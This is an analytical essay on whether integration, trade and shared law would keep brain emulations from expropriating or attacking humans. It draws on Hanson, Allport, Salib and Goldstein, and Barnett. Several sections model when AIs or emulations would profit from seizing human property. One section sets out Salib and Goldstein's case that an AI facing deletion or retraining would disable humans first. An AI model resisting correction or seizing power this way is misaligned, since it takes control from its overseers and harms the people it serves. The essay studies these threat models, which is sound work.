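# Would contact and trade keep brain emulations friendly toward humans?

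## Brain emulations and the argument for integrating them with humans

A brain emulation is a software model of one person's brain, detailed enough to have that person's memories, skills and temperament and to behave as they would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but economists and philosophers have asked for decades what would happen if somebody did. An emulation could do a person's job. Its owner could copy it in moments, and with enough hardware it could think far faster than a biological human. A large population of emulations might soon run most of the economy. Some people fear that they would then turn on humans. One hopeful reply is that they would not if the two groups lived, worked and traded together, because emulations would like humans and would lose by harming them.

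### How an emulation would be made

The economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) gave an early account of brain emulation and of the hope that integrating emulations with humans would keep peace between them. Hanson called emulations "uploads" then and "ems" later. He supposed that neuroscientists might understand the small parts of a brain, such as cells and synapses, well before anyone understood how the whole produces thought. With a good enough model of how each part responds to its inputs, technicians could take a real brain apart, record every part's state and connections, and run the assembled model on a computer. He compares this to porting software, since a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without knowing why the program works. He therefore thought emulations might arrive before anyone designed a human-level artificial intelligence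 from scratch. That order looks much less likely now than in 1994, but his argument about peace between emulations and humans does not depend on it.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuroscientific version of the procedure with more steps. It starts with recordings of neural activity in a living brain. After death, researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron through the images. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. The researchers then build a computer model from this diagram and tune it until its activity matches the recordings. The scan destroys the brain, but Hanson expected some people to volunteer.

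Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that behaves like the original because the same internal causes are at work in it. They call a model that matches the outputs in some other way a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The distinction matters for arguments from human psychology, because there is little ground to expect a model to react as a human would to friendship, threats or profit in untested situations unless it works for the same reasons as the original.

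By that standard, researchers are far from emulating a human brain and have not yet fully emulated a fly's. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals, including the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, with 139,255. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Nobody has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at single-neuron resolution. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a larger model, a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons that runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, but its builders worked from databases of cell types and connections, so it does not copy any particular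 mouse's brain.

The boldest recent claim came in March 2026, when Michael Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that his startup Eon Systems had connected a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body, with "91% behavior accuracy". The model uses real wiring data, but much of the rest is assumed. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the underlying brain model gives every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure them cell by cell. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* adds that the brain model only chose among a few commands such as "walk forward" or "groom", and ready-made controllers in the body model carried them out. A short script of rules could have produced much the same video. For *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the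 University of Washington attached a worm's connectome to a fly's simulated body, trained the connections between the two, and got a fly that walked, so a walking simulation is poor evidence that anyone has emulated a fly's brain. No human emulation exists, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, whose author is an optimist, puts the first one a few decades away.

### Copying, speed and virtual habitats

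According to Slate Star Codex's review of Hanson's later book on the subject, emulations would differ from the people they came from in that they could run at different speeds, live in virtual worlds, and be copied.

A copy starts out identical to its original and then diverges as the two have different experiences. Hanson illustrates the economics with an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy's wages would cover a life worth living plus repayments on the loan that bought its hardware. A few such lawyers would make enough copies to drive the wage for contract law down to about the lowest that any one of them will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers may then be copies of one woman. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson extends this to nearly every job. He expects almost all wages to end up within a factor of about four of the cost of renting an emulation's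 hardware, and most of the money to go to the copies of about a thousand exceptionally productive people.

Subjective speed is how much experience a mind has per unit of clock time, relative to a biological human. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed over a very wide range, so one emulation at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much to run as 1,000 emulations at human speed. He takes 1,000 times human speed as typical. At that speed, an emulation experiences 1,000 years in one clock year, and a remark that takes a human five seconds to say lasts well over an hour for the emulation listening.

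A virtual habitat is a simulated environment in which emulations live and work without having to meet biological humans. In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagined many emulations in tiny physical bodies, and expected them to stay familiar with the physical world for a long time because so much useful work consists of handling physical things. In his 2016 book, he shifted his emphasis to virtual life, with most emulations working in virtual offices and resting in virtual luxury.

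### The 1994 argument

Hanson thought humans could do very well in an economy with uploads. Their wages would fall, but total wealth would rise, and a human who owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. This depends on the uploads repaying their loans, so he asks what would happen if they refused and took other people's capital by force. That would be expropriation, the taking of property from its owners by force or by changing the law, without fair payment. He answers in only a few paragraphs near the end of the essay.

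1. Most societies contain many subgroups that could take over by force if their members coordinated. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight.
2. Such revolts are rare, so the ability to take over does not by itself lead to an attempt.
3. One thing that holds short people back is the precedent. If the tall go tonight, blond people might go next week, and nobody can tell where it would end.
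4. Another is that short people live among tall people and have tall friends.
5. Violence is more common between groups that geography or culture keeps apart. Neighbouring nations go to war, ethnic minorities revolt against governments run by other ethnicities, and slaves and segregated classes rebel.
6. So the best way to keep the peace with uploads is to integrate them as fully as possible.

He uses "integration" to mean that uploads should live and work with ordinary people, and should lend and sell through the same institutions. He advises against treating them as property, taxing them especially heavily, or banishing them "into space, the seas, or the attic" to spare other people's feelings.

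The argument is attractive because it doesn't require uploads to be weak or exceptionally good, only about as restrained towards humans as people already are towards the tall. But height is an odd comparison. People don't organise or vote by height, or inherit grievances about it, and that may explain the peace between short and tall people better than friendship does. Emulations would differ from humans in how they live, what they need and how they reproduce, and people do form sides around such differences.

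The examples of separated groups are also hard to interpret. Slaves are segregated, but they would have reason to rebel however many free people they knew. Hostility can also cause separation, since people who fear each other move apart. So the pattern Hanson points to, even if it is real, does not show how much peace would come from mixing two groups and changing nothing else. But the integration he proposes also includes legal standing, access to credit and freedom from ownership, and it might work through those even if the friendships did little.

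Twenty-two years later, Hanson offered a more guarded version in a book passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a debate with him on Econlib. Hanson writes that a "reasonable hope" is that biological humans become the retirees of the new world. He suggests that emulations may be reluctant to expropriate or exterminate humans if the two groups rely on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if emulations keep many direct social ties to humans. Caplan objects that fast emulations would have many generations to change their minds. Hanson replies that a reasonable hope is quite different from "don't worry" and that he can offer few guarantees. The book's policy advice still includes mixing human and emulation institutions.

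### Restraint by attitude and restraint by incentive

Both versions conflate two restraints, contact and interdependence. Contact affects attitudes, because friendship with tall people changes how a short person feels about harming them. A short person who shares a bank or court with tall people, or who fears being the next victim, also expects to gain less from harming them, so interdependence works through incentives.

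Emulations could like humans without having an economic interest in protecting human property, and the reverse is also possible. An emulation might be fond of its human colleagues and still belong to a group of copies that would profit by cancelling every human shareholding. Another might despise humans but leave their property alone because its own savings are in the same funds. Reducing prejudice also may not reduce hostility, since prejudice is an attitude, while hostility, in the sense that matters here, is a willingness to attack, expropriate or deliberately harm the other group.

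The psychologist Gordon Allport gave the classic statement of the claim about attitudes in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), drawing on American studies of racially mixed housing and of Black and white men who had served together. His contact hypothesis was that personal contact reduces prejudice when the members of the two groups have equal status within the situation, share goals, cooperate to reach them, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. He warned that casual contact could make prejudice worse. Hanson's argument also requires what psychologists call generalization, which means that the better attitude has to spread from the people one has met to their whole group and change how one treats strangers in it.

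The claim about incentives is older. Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that commerce naturally leads to peace, because two nations that trade come to depend on each other, one needing to buy and the other to sell. (He also thought that commerce cures destructive prejudices, which is closer to Allport's idea.) Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that the spirit of commerce cannot coexist with war and sooner or later takes hold of every people, though he also wanted republican constitutions and a federation of states. The English journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that credit and finance had tied modern economies together so tightly that a conqueror who confiscated the wealth of the conquered would wreck his own. He concluded that war had become futile, not that it had become impossible. The claim that trade between two parties makes war between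 them less likely, known as the commercial peace, descends from these three writers.

Emulations' incentives depend in large part on computing hardware, which they need as humans need food and housing. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the technology looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, and more likely to be destabilizing if processor time is easy to steal. This conclusion does not depend on goodwill between emulations and humans.

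### What could weaken the restraints

Hanson recommends mixing emulations in with humans, but the economy he forecasts would steadily separate them. Three features of that economy would cause most of the separation.

Living in separate habitats would remove occasions for contact between emulations and humans. In *The Age of Em*, many emulated workers belong to teams whose members are created together, end or retire together, and mostly socialize with each other. Nobody would need to force these workers to live apart from humans, because their work and friends would already be in the emulations' habitat.

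Running fast makes contact with humans harder, even for an emulation that wants it. Hanson's 1994 essay argues that very fast hardware may not be worth its price at first, because most of an upload's co-workers are human and most machinery runs at a human pace. As the share of uploads grows, communities that standardize on higher speeds become economical. If he is right, emulations would have the most contact with humans in the early years, when emulations are few, and the least when they are numerous enough to be dangerous. Great speed also affects incentives, because it gives emulations many more occasions to reconsider a bargain that humans regard as settled.

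The falling value of human work weakens the interdependence between humans and emulations. Trade binds two groups most securely when each supplies something different that the other needs. Hanson expects biological humans to be unable to earn wages at all. They would live on their investments, and their share of the world's wealth would shrink even as the total they owned grew quickly. Humans would then offer emulations only capital, which can be stolen, and no longer labour, which is lost when the worker dies. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls this retirement scenario too optimistic for this reason, arguing that clever enough uploads should find a way to take all the income. Hanson's comparison with today's retirees implies a reply, since they cannot earn wages either and we rarely kill them or steal from them.

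That is a fair point, but workers today have retired parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas no emulation expects to become a biological human. The closest equivalent to retirees is the old emulations Hanson describes elsewhere in the book, who can no longer compete and retire to cheap, slow hardware. A working emulation that expected to retire this way would have a selfish reason to want a firm rule against the fast robbing the slow. It is harder to say whether the rule would also cover humans, since emulations could easily write one that protected only their own.

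Allport's first condition, equal status, would be hard to meet between a busy emulation and a slow, idle human living on dividends. Hanson predicts that emulations will feel gratitude towards humans, "but not respect", and that speed will mark status even among emulations.

### How far evidence about humans applies

No brain emulations exist to study, so the evidence has to come from people. Relying on it is reasonable for the first emulations, because an accurate emulation would start with the original person's mental habits, friends and family, and with whatever that person had learned about keeping promises. If working beside strangers makes people less hostile to them, it should have the same effect on a new emulation, at least while it runs at roughly human speed.

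Hanson gives some reasons to think the resemblance would last. Brains are so complex and so poorly understood that he expects only limited changes to them to be useful, and he says the features that support social interaction are among the most entrenched. The traits he thinks employers would favour are not alarming either. He expects emulations to be agreeable and conscientious and, because most would be subjectively old, to prefer peace to excitement.

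Copying still weakens the inference, even if the copied minds are not altered. An experiment on contact measures an average over many different people. If copies of a thousand people earned most of the world's wages, the average human response would matter much less than the responses of those thousand, who would not have been chosen at random. A person unaffected by contact barely changes the average in a study of ten thousand people, but a billion copies of that person could be a large part of the population.

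Friendships are also hard to copy. In Hanson's example of the lawyer, the original keeps her spouse and her job while the copy starts from scratch. A million copies of a man may all remember the same human sister, but she could speak to only 960 of them a day, even if she spent sixteen hours on one-minute calls. The number of emulations can grow as fast as factories make hardware, which is faster than the number of humans available to befriend them can grow.

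Selection could then change what the emulations are like. In the 1994 essay, Hanson expects the values that come to dominate to be those of the few initial uploads most willing to work hard for very little, and he expects investors to speed this up by seeking out capable people with "extreme and pliable values". This process doesn't select for hostility to humans, but it doesn't select against it either unless hostility costs money. Competition would also tend to remove warmth towards people who buy and sell little, as it does other luxuries. After the first rounds of copying, Hanson thinks the pace of change would depend on how fast a person's values can drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances, and an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would go through a century of such drift in about five weeks.

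## What emulations would lose by attacking humans

Suppose emulations felt nothing for humans and cared only about their own wealth. Whether they would attack then depends on what they could take and what they would lose by taking it. Let q be the chance that an attack succeeds, W the human wealth that a successful attack would capture, c the cost of fighting, s the emulations' yearly gain from trade with humans, and r the yearly rate of interest. On average, an attack brings in qW − c. It also ends trade, and a gain of s every year for ever is worth s/r today, since s/r in the bank would earn s in interest each year. So an attack pays when

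qW − c > s/r

Suppose, with invented numbers, that W = 500, q = 0.9, c = 100, s = 20 and r = 5%. Attacking is worth 0.9 × 500 − 100 = 350 and trading is worth 20/0.05 = 400, so trading is better for the emulations. If humans become less useful and s falls to 5, trading is worth only 100 and attacking is better. If humans then lose most of their wealth and W falls to 20, an attack would cost more than it could capture, so trading is better again.

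The retirement Hanson hopes for would leave humans vulnerable, because people living on their investments would have an s close to zero and a large W. With s at zero and the other numbers as they were at the start, an attack is profitable once human wealth exceeds c/q, or about 111. Being poor would protect humans only while attacking is expensive. Emulations that controlled the legislature could take human property by passing a law, at almost no cost and with almost no chance of failure. If c = 0 and q = 1, an attack is profitable whenever rW is greater than s. Humans would then be safe only if emulations gained more each year from trading with them than humans drew in income from their property. With W at 500, that income is 25 a year.

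The variable s should include only what a seizure would destroy, such as human work or knowledge that nobody can extract by force. It should not include the use of human-owned machines, because emulations that seized the machines could keep using them and stop paying dividends.

Emulations might also foresee that humans would not stay useful. Suppose s stays at 20 for ten years and then drops to zero. Attacking at once is still worth 350. Trading for ten years and attacking afterwards is worth about 154 for the trade plus 215 for the later attack, or 369 altogether, so patient emulations would wait. Ten peaceful years of trade would therefore be poor evidence that the peace would last, and humans who understood this would have a reason to strike first while they could. (Fast growth would probably raise r as well, which makes all future trade worth less today.)

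Since fighting is wasteful, both sides could usually do better by bargaining. When s is 5, the emulations gain 250 more by attacking than by trading, while humans expect to lose 450 in property. If humans handed over slightly more than half of their 500 in return for peace, both sides would be better off than if they fought. But nothing would stop the emulations from demanding more. Once humans had 250 left, attacking would still gain the emulations 25 more than trading, and the demands would end only when humans were down to about 222. The emulations would then have expropriated more than half of human property, though without bloodshed.

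The inequality leaves out affection, but it is easy to add. An emulation who would hate to see humans hurt has a higher c, so friendship and trade could each make up for some lack of the other.

### Trading with a much better worker

The usual argument that s would stay above zero is based on comparative advantage, which economists use to explain why rich countries trade with poor ones. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would. It can have one even if it is worse than its partner at making everything.

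Suppose an emulation can make 1,000 units of good A or 1,000 units of good B in an hour, and a human can make 2 of A or 1 of B. The emulation is 500 times better at making A and 1,000 times better at making B. But the emulation gives up one B for each A it makes, whereas the human gives up only half a B. So the human should make A and trade it for B. If one A trades for three-quarters of a B, both gain. The human trades the 2 A from an hour's work for 1.5 B, instead of the 1 B he could have made himself. The emulation gets those 2 A for 1.5 B, instead of giving up 2 B to make them.

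The emulation gains little, though. The human won't take less than 1 B for his 2 A, since he could have made 1 B himself. At that rate, the emulation gets 2 A for the effort of making 1 A. It therefore gains at most 1 A per hour of human work, an amount it could make itself in 3.6 seconds.

The theorem also takes each side's resources as given and compares only trading with not trading, which leaves out robbery. But humans occupy land and use energy that could run more emulations. In the example, a human who works eight hours a day adds at most 8 A to what the emulations have. The land and energy that keep him alive would add just as much if they could run one three-thousandth of an emulation around the clock. If they could run more than that, the emulations would do better by taking them. They could potentially run far more. Hanson calculated in 1994 that an upload's brain could run at about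 260 times human speed on 16 watts, if somebody learned to build computers out of nanometre-sized mechanical parts. A human body uses about 100 watts, enough for six of those brains.

Even so, some trade could survive, depending on which resource is scarce. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, imagine an artificial intelligence that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it has plenty of energy but is short of computer chips, it may gladly pay humans in energy to look after its servers, because humans don't run on chips and every chip-hour it saves goes into finding primes. If it is short of energy, humans compete with it for the resource it most needs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

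Emulations would probably start out short of chips. Factories can make more chips, but each one needs power, so energy and land would likely become the scarce resources instead. If so, humans would have useful work for some time, but perhaps not permanently.

Emulations would gain less from trading with humans because they could copy themselves. Salib and Goldstein explain comparative advantage with Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that time is worth $500, so she pays Betty, an accountant, $300 to do it. Alice's time is worth that much because there is only one of her. An emulated Alice could rent hardware for a copy to do the taxes. If the hardware cost $1 an hour, Betty would have to charge less than 50 cents for the return to beat the copy's price. Salib and Goldstein recognize that software minds can copy themselves, so they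 look for the limit in chips or energy instead of time.

### Ants and starvation wages

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or checking for smoke inside walls. She thinks people misunderstand why we don't trade with ants when they cite it, as they often do, to doubt that much more powerful minds would trade with us. By her rough figures, a colony of a million could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 worth of sugar a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Nobody can force ants to do this work, and someone who killed the colony would get only its dirt and a few crumbs.

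She argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them. We can't tell them what we want or offer to pay for it, and an ant may not remember a promise long enough to keep it. Emulations wouldn't have this problem with humans, at least if they ran at similar speeds to us, because they would speak our languages and remember having been human.

Grace acknowledges a limit to this argument. Ants can do many things that humans can't, but there may eventually be nothing that humans can do and advanced AI cannot. Emulations would reach that point early, at least in mental work. She adds that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of killing it. This is true, and such a deal could save lives, but humans would still lose the places they agreed to leave, even if they got something in return.

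So some gain from trade probably survives a very large difference in ability. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025 by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, Matthew Barnett explains why this gain might be too small to live on. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means technology that can replace human workers at every task, which would include emulations with good robot bodies.

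Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = T × L^a × K^b, where T is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to one or less. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is aT × L^(a−1) × K^b. Since a is less than one, the wage falls as L grows if T and K stay the same. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, for example, increasing labour a hundredfold cuts the wage by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage doesn't change.

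Capital may lag behind for a while, because it is easier to double the number of computers than the number of railways. But in the long run, Barnett worries mainly that some inputs, such as land, cannot grow at all. Suppose labour's exponent is 0.6, capital's 0.3 and land's 0.1. A hundredfold increase in both labour and capital then cuts the wage by 37%, and technology has to become 58% more productive to make up for it. Barnett thinks technology might keep up for many years, since a huge population of artificial researchers would invent a lot. But it can't keep up forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

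When wages fell too low in the past, people starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. This doesn't happen when the workers are software, so wages can fall to the cost of running a program, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and about a two in three chance within 100. He argues that comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that people can find work at some wage, which may not buy enough food.

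*The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, describes a less steady path, in which wages probably rise at first and then collapse once automation passes some threshold. As long as a few necessary tasks still need people, production is limited by how much of that work people can do, and they can charge a lot for it. Once machines can do enough of these tasks, labour is no longer scarce. If so, humans might be most valuable to emulations shortly before they stop being valuable, and a high s would not be evidence of a safe future.

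None of this would necessarily make humans poor. In *Life after work*, a post on the blog of a company that wants to automate all labour, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse. Like Hanson, they still expect most people to live much better on investments and other income. They may be right about living standards, but that again means a high W and a low s.

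### A game with contracts

In the inequality, only emulations decide whether to attack, but in Salib and Goldstein's model humans can attack too. They write about AI systems that can plan, want things that humans don't want, and are roughly as powerful as humans. Under present law, such a system belongs to the company that made it. The company would want to delete or retrain a system with goals of its own, and the state would back the company. A system that foresaw this would have reason to disable humans first.

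The payoffs are simplified and form a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably keep the two sides from fighting. Salib and Goldstein suppose that, with such a right, humans exploit AIs without destroying them, and an AI that obeys gets 1,500 while humans get 3,500. This is stable because the AI would get only 1,000 by fighting back and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. The two shares add up to 5,000, the value of a one-sided attack. If that value were 3,999, no split could work, because the AI needs at least 1,000 and humans need at least 3,000. AIs would also doubt that humans would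 keep respecting a right that costs them money.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. A court can enforce a contract to swap computing time for a vaccine, but nobody could enforce a contract not to fight, because the winner would control the courts. In the model, each such trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained more than 5,000, which is more than a surprise attack would have brought.

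This sum ignores interest. According to a footnote in the article, discounting future gains would generally just mean that more rounds were needed, but that is true only if the discount rate is very low. At 1% a round, an endless series of 3s is worth about 300 today, so no number of rounds would match an attack. The rate would have to be below about 0.06% a round, which might be realistic if trades were frequent. At 5% a year, for instance, trade is worth more than an attack if each side gains more than 250 a year from it, which would take about 83 rounds. The earlier inequality gives the same answer if an attack is worth 5,000.

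Contract rights don't rule out war either. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Expectations of war and of peace are both self-fulfilling. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side has reason to hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough. More valuable trade makes peace easier to reach, but each side still needs some trust in the other at the start, and personal acquaintance might be one source of it.

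The part of the model about ownership applies fully to emulations. An emulation is software, and if the law allowed its owner to delete it, it would face the same choice as the AI. The conflict of goals applies less well, because an emulation starts with the goals of an ordinary person. The assumption that each side acts as one player also applies less well. Salib and Goldstein defend it for AIs by arguing that identical copies could easily coordinate. Emulations of a thousand different people would have rivalries and secrets, and some would report a plot to the others. A large group of copies of one person might still act together.

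The model fits a mature emulation economy worst. Salib and Goldstein limit it to AIs of moderate power, which might win a war with humans but can't be sure of it. They also would not let AIs reproduce freely, because a population that can copy itself at will could soon outnumber humans and upset the incentives that keep the peace. But Hanson's economy depends on copying. Legal limits strict enough to keep the model's payoffs steady would prevent the population explosion he describes, and without such limits emulations would soon be too powerful for the model to apply.

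The scheme also works only if human labour stays valuable, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Once humans had nothing to offer, AIs would do best by seizing what humans own. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that humans might deter this with a "dead hand", a system that would deliberately reduce W by destroying valuable resources if AIs took over. This system might especially frighten emulations, who would be living on some of the hardware it would destroy, but it would be dangerous to leave running.

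### Sheltering under the emulations' law

If s falls to nearly nothing, trade can no longer protect humans, and the best remaining argument is that law could. In a 2009 blog post about robots, Hanson compared humans in that situation to people choosing a foreign country to retire to, who need not care much about what the locals believe or enjoy as long as the locals respect their property. He thought that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, humans could live very comfortably on their savings in a world they barely understood.

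The same reasoning applies to emulations, and it is close to the 1994 worry about who would be next. Emulations who robbed humans would weaken the law that protects their own property. This adds a term to the inequality. Let E be the emulations' own wealth and d the fraction of it they would lose because property had become less safe. An attack then pays only if

qW − c > s/r + dE

Suppose s is zero and emulations own 100,000 while humans own 500. An attack that brought the emulations 350 would lose them money overall if it lowered the value of their property by more than 0.35%, and stock markets often move more than that in a day. This protection doesn't depend on whether humans can do anything useful, and it gets stronger as the human share of wealth shrinks, because the emulations would have less to gain relative to what they risk.

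But the gains and losses would fall on different emulations. A faction with 1% of the emulations' wealth would bear 1% of the loss, or 3.5 in this example, and might keep the whole gain of 350. It would hold back only if other owners were ready to stop it. Those owners would need courts and police that act routinely, without first working out whether these particular victims are worth the trouble.

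Debt is another difficulty. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of rich merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese, because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had put the borrower in prison. The shared-law argument depends on this kind of wider damage. But the foreigners suffered because they had lent money to the victims. In Hanson's 1994 economy, many emulations instead owe money to firms that humans own, so they would gain if the debts disappeared.

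Hanson suggests that lenders could deter ordinary defaults by refusing to lend to any emulation if another copy from the same family had deliberately failed to repay. Each family would then have a reason to make sure its members repaid. This would be less effective against a general default. If all the families refused to repay their debts to humans at once, and plenty of emulations had money to lend, no family would find it harder to borrow afterwards.

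### Could emulations rob only humans?

The shared-law argument fails if emulations can take human property without making their own any less safe, so that d is zero. They might try to do this with a law that nobody with a biological brain may own shares. Such a law would be short and simple to apply, and every emulation would know that it was exempt and could be confident of staying exempt. Tall people would have no such assurance under a rule against short people, because somebody could always raise the cut-off.

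The law can treat groups very differently for a long time and still protect everyone else, and people already live comfortably with such distinctions. Salib and Goldstein note that factory farming is legal and common, although many animals can suffer. People don't feel that their savings are less secure because animals can't own property. American courts also enforce the contracts of immigrants who aren't allowed to vote in federal elections.

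Robbing humans would alarm other owners much more than the way humans treat pigs does, because pigs have never owned anything. When people lose property they have held for years, every owner learns that those in power can cancel a good title when it suits them. Humans would also not be the only group that is easy to identify. Each family of copies comes from one person, so anybody could check who belonged to it. A small family whose skills had gone out of date would be outnumbered and unproductive, just like humans, and so would the old emulations who had retired to slow hardware. These minorities would want to know why the majority had robbed humans. They might feel safe if most emulations had come to think of humans as a kind of animal, but they would have reason to worry if the majority had done it because humans were rich and humans couldn't resist.

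Mixed ownership would also help. If humans and emulations had spent decades investing in the same funds and buying assets from each other, it would be hard to decide how a law against human ownership applied to a fund with both kinds of member, or to an emulation who had inherited a house from a human sister. The courts might take years to settle such questions, and investors would be nervous in the meantime. Integration therefore raises d in the inequality. This is probably the strongest reason for Hanson's advice to mix human and emulation institutions.

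Patient emulations could get around this. They could set up their own banks and buy humans out of the mixed funds at a fair price before changing the law. Or they could tax human owners a little more each year, so that no single step frightened anyone else. Salib and Goldstein observe that few governments tax foreigners so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because a government that did so would lose the benefits of dealing with them. That reason disappears along with s. The argument also assumes that emulations need protection from one another. If a single family of copies controlled the hardware and the police, it would not need impartial courts, and humans could not rely on such courts to protect them.

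Separating the legal rights of humans from those of emulations looks possible, but likely to do emulations a lot of damage if they rush it. Shared law should therefore protect humans fairly well against sudden confiscation, but poorly against a gradual legal separation.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper about AI, gives a more general reason to doubt that institutions would keep protecting people whom nobody needs. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. These systems have also always needed human work and thought, so one that failed to support basic human needs would eventually collapse.

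The need for human work is easy to overlook because it has never gone away. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. A government funded by taxes on workers has to keep those workers alive and more or less willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues think that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented. If they are right, Hanson's retirees would be vulnerable, because judges and legislators would depend on emulations for their budgets, and many would be emulations themselves. They might keep hearing human cases out of habit, but nobody with power would lose much if they stopped.

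Humans could also lose out without anybody breaking the law, and enforcing contracts would not prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AIs outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities, and the supply chains that humans depend on are neglected. Emulations don't eat or breathe, so they might let farms close and the air get dirty without meaning any harm.

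Rising prices would benefit humans who owned the land and the power stations, but would hurt people who owned little apart from their ability to work, as a large part of the world does today. Hanson saw this problem in 1994 and proposed letting people exchange a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. They would have to do so before their wages fell, while many still saw no need to.

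Nobody has seen an economy that could do without human work, so the claim that institutions serve people largely because they need people is an extrapolation. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled, humans might have useful jobs indefinitely. That objection has less force against emulations, because a working emulation can already do a person's mental work, and hardware only has to become cheap enough for it to do that work for less than the person would.

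Hanson can accept much of what Kulveit and colleagues claim. If institutions serve those who keep them going, emulations will have courts and property law, because they will want protection from each other. The disagreement is over whether humans would keep their place in that system, which depends partly on how much humans own. In the example where humans own 500 and emulations own 100,000, interest at 5% gives humans 25 a year and emulations 5,000. By leaving humans their property, emulations would give up about 0.5% of the income they could have, and caution or old affection might be enough to make them do so. They would need much more of either if humans still owned a third of everything.

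## How a large difference in speed changes the calculation

Old affection for humans would have to last a very long time if emulations ran as fast as Hanson expects. Hanson trusts his figure of 1,000 times human speed only to within a factor of four, so the true one could be anywhere from 250 to 4,000. He expects the first emulations to run at about human speed and most to move to the faster speed early on. Typical speeds might then fall slowly, because signals take longer to cross a growing city. At 1,000 times human speed, clock time converts like this:

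| Clock time | Time for the emulation |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 hours |
| 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 19 years |
| 1 month | 83 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years |

### Keeping a human friend

If an emulation runs 1,000 times as fast as a human, a human who takes a minute to reply keeps it waiting for almost 17 hours. If it stays fast through an hour's call, the call takes 1,000 hours of its time, about as many as a full-time employee works in six months. The emulation would do better to write and do other things while it waits, though a reply that took an hour would seem to take six weeks. People can stay friends by letter, but Allport had in mind people who cooperate towards shared goals, and few teams would want to wait about a year whenever a human colleague slept on a decision.

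The emulation could instead slow down for the call by moving to different hardware. The call would then feel like an hour to both sides, but the emulation's companions would live through six weeks without it. That might be bearable, since the calls would be rare. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson puts an emulation's useful career at perhaps a subjective century, which is 37 days by the clock. A human who called every Sunday would reach the same emulation once every 19 years of its life, or about five times in its career. But an emulation that wanted an hour with its human friend in every week of its own life would have to slow down for an hour after every ten minutes of clock time, and would miss about 85% of what its companions did.

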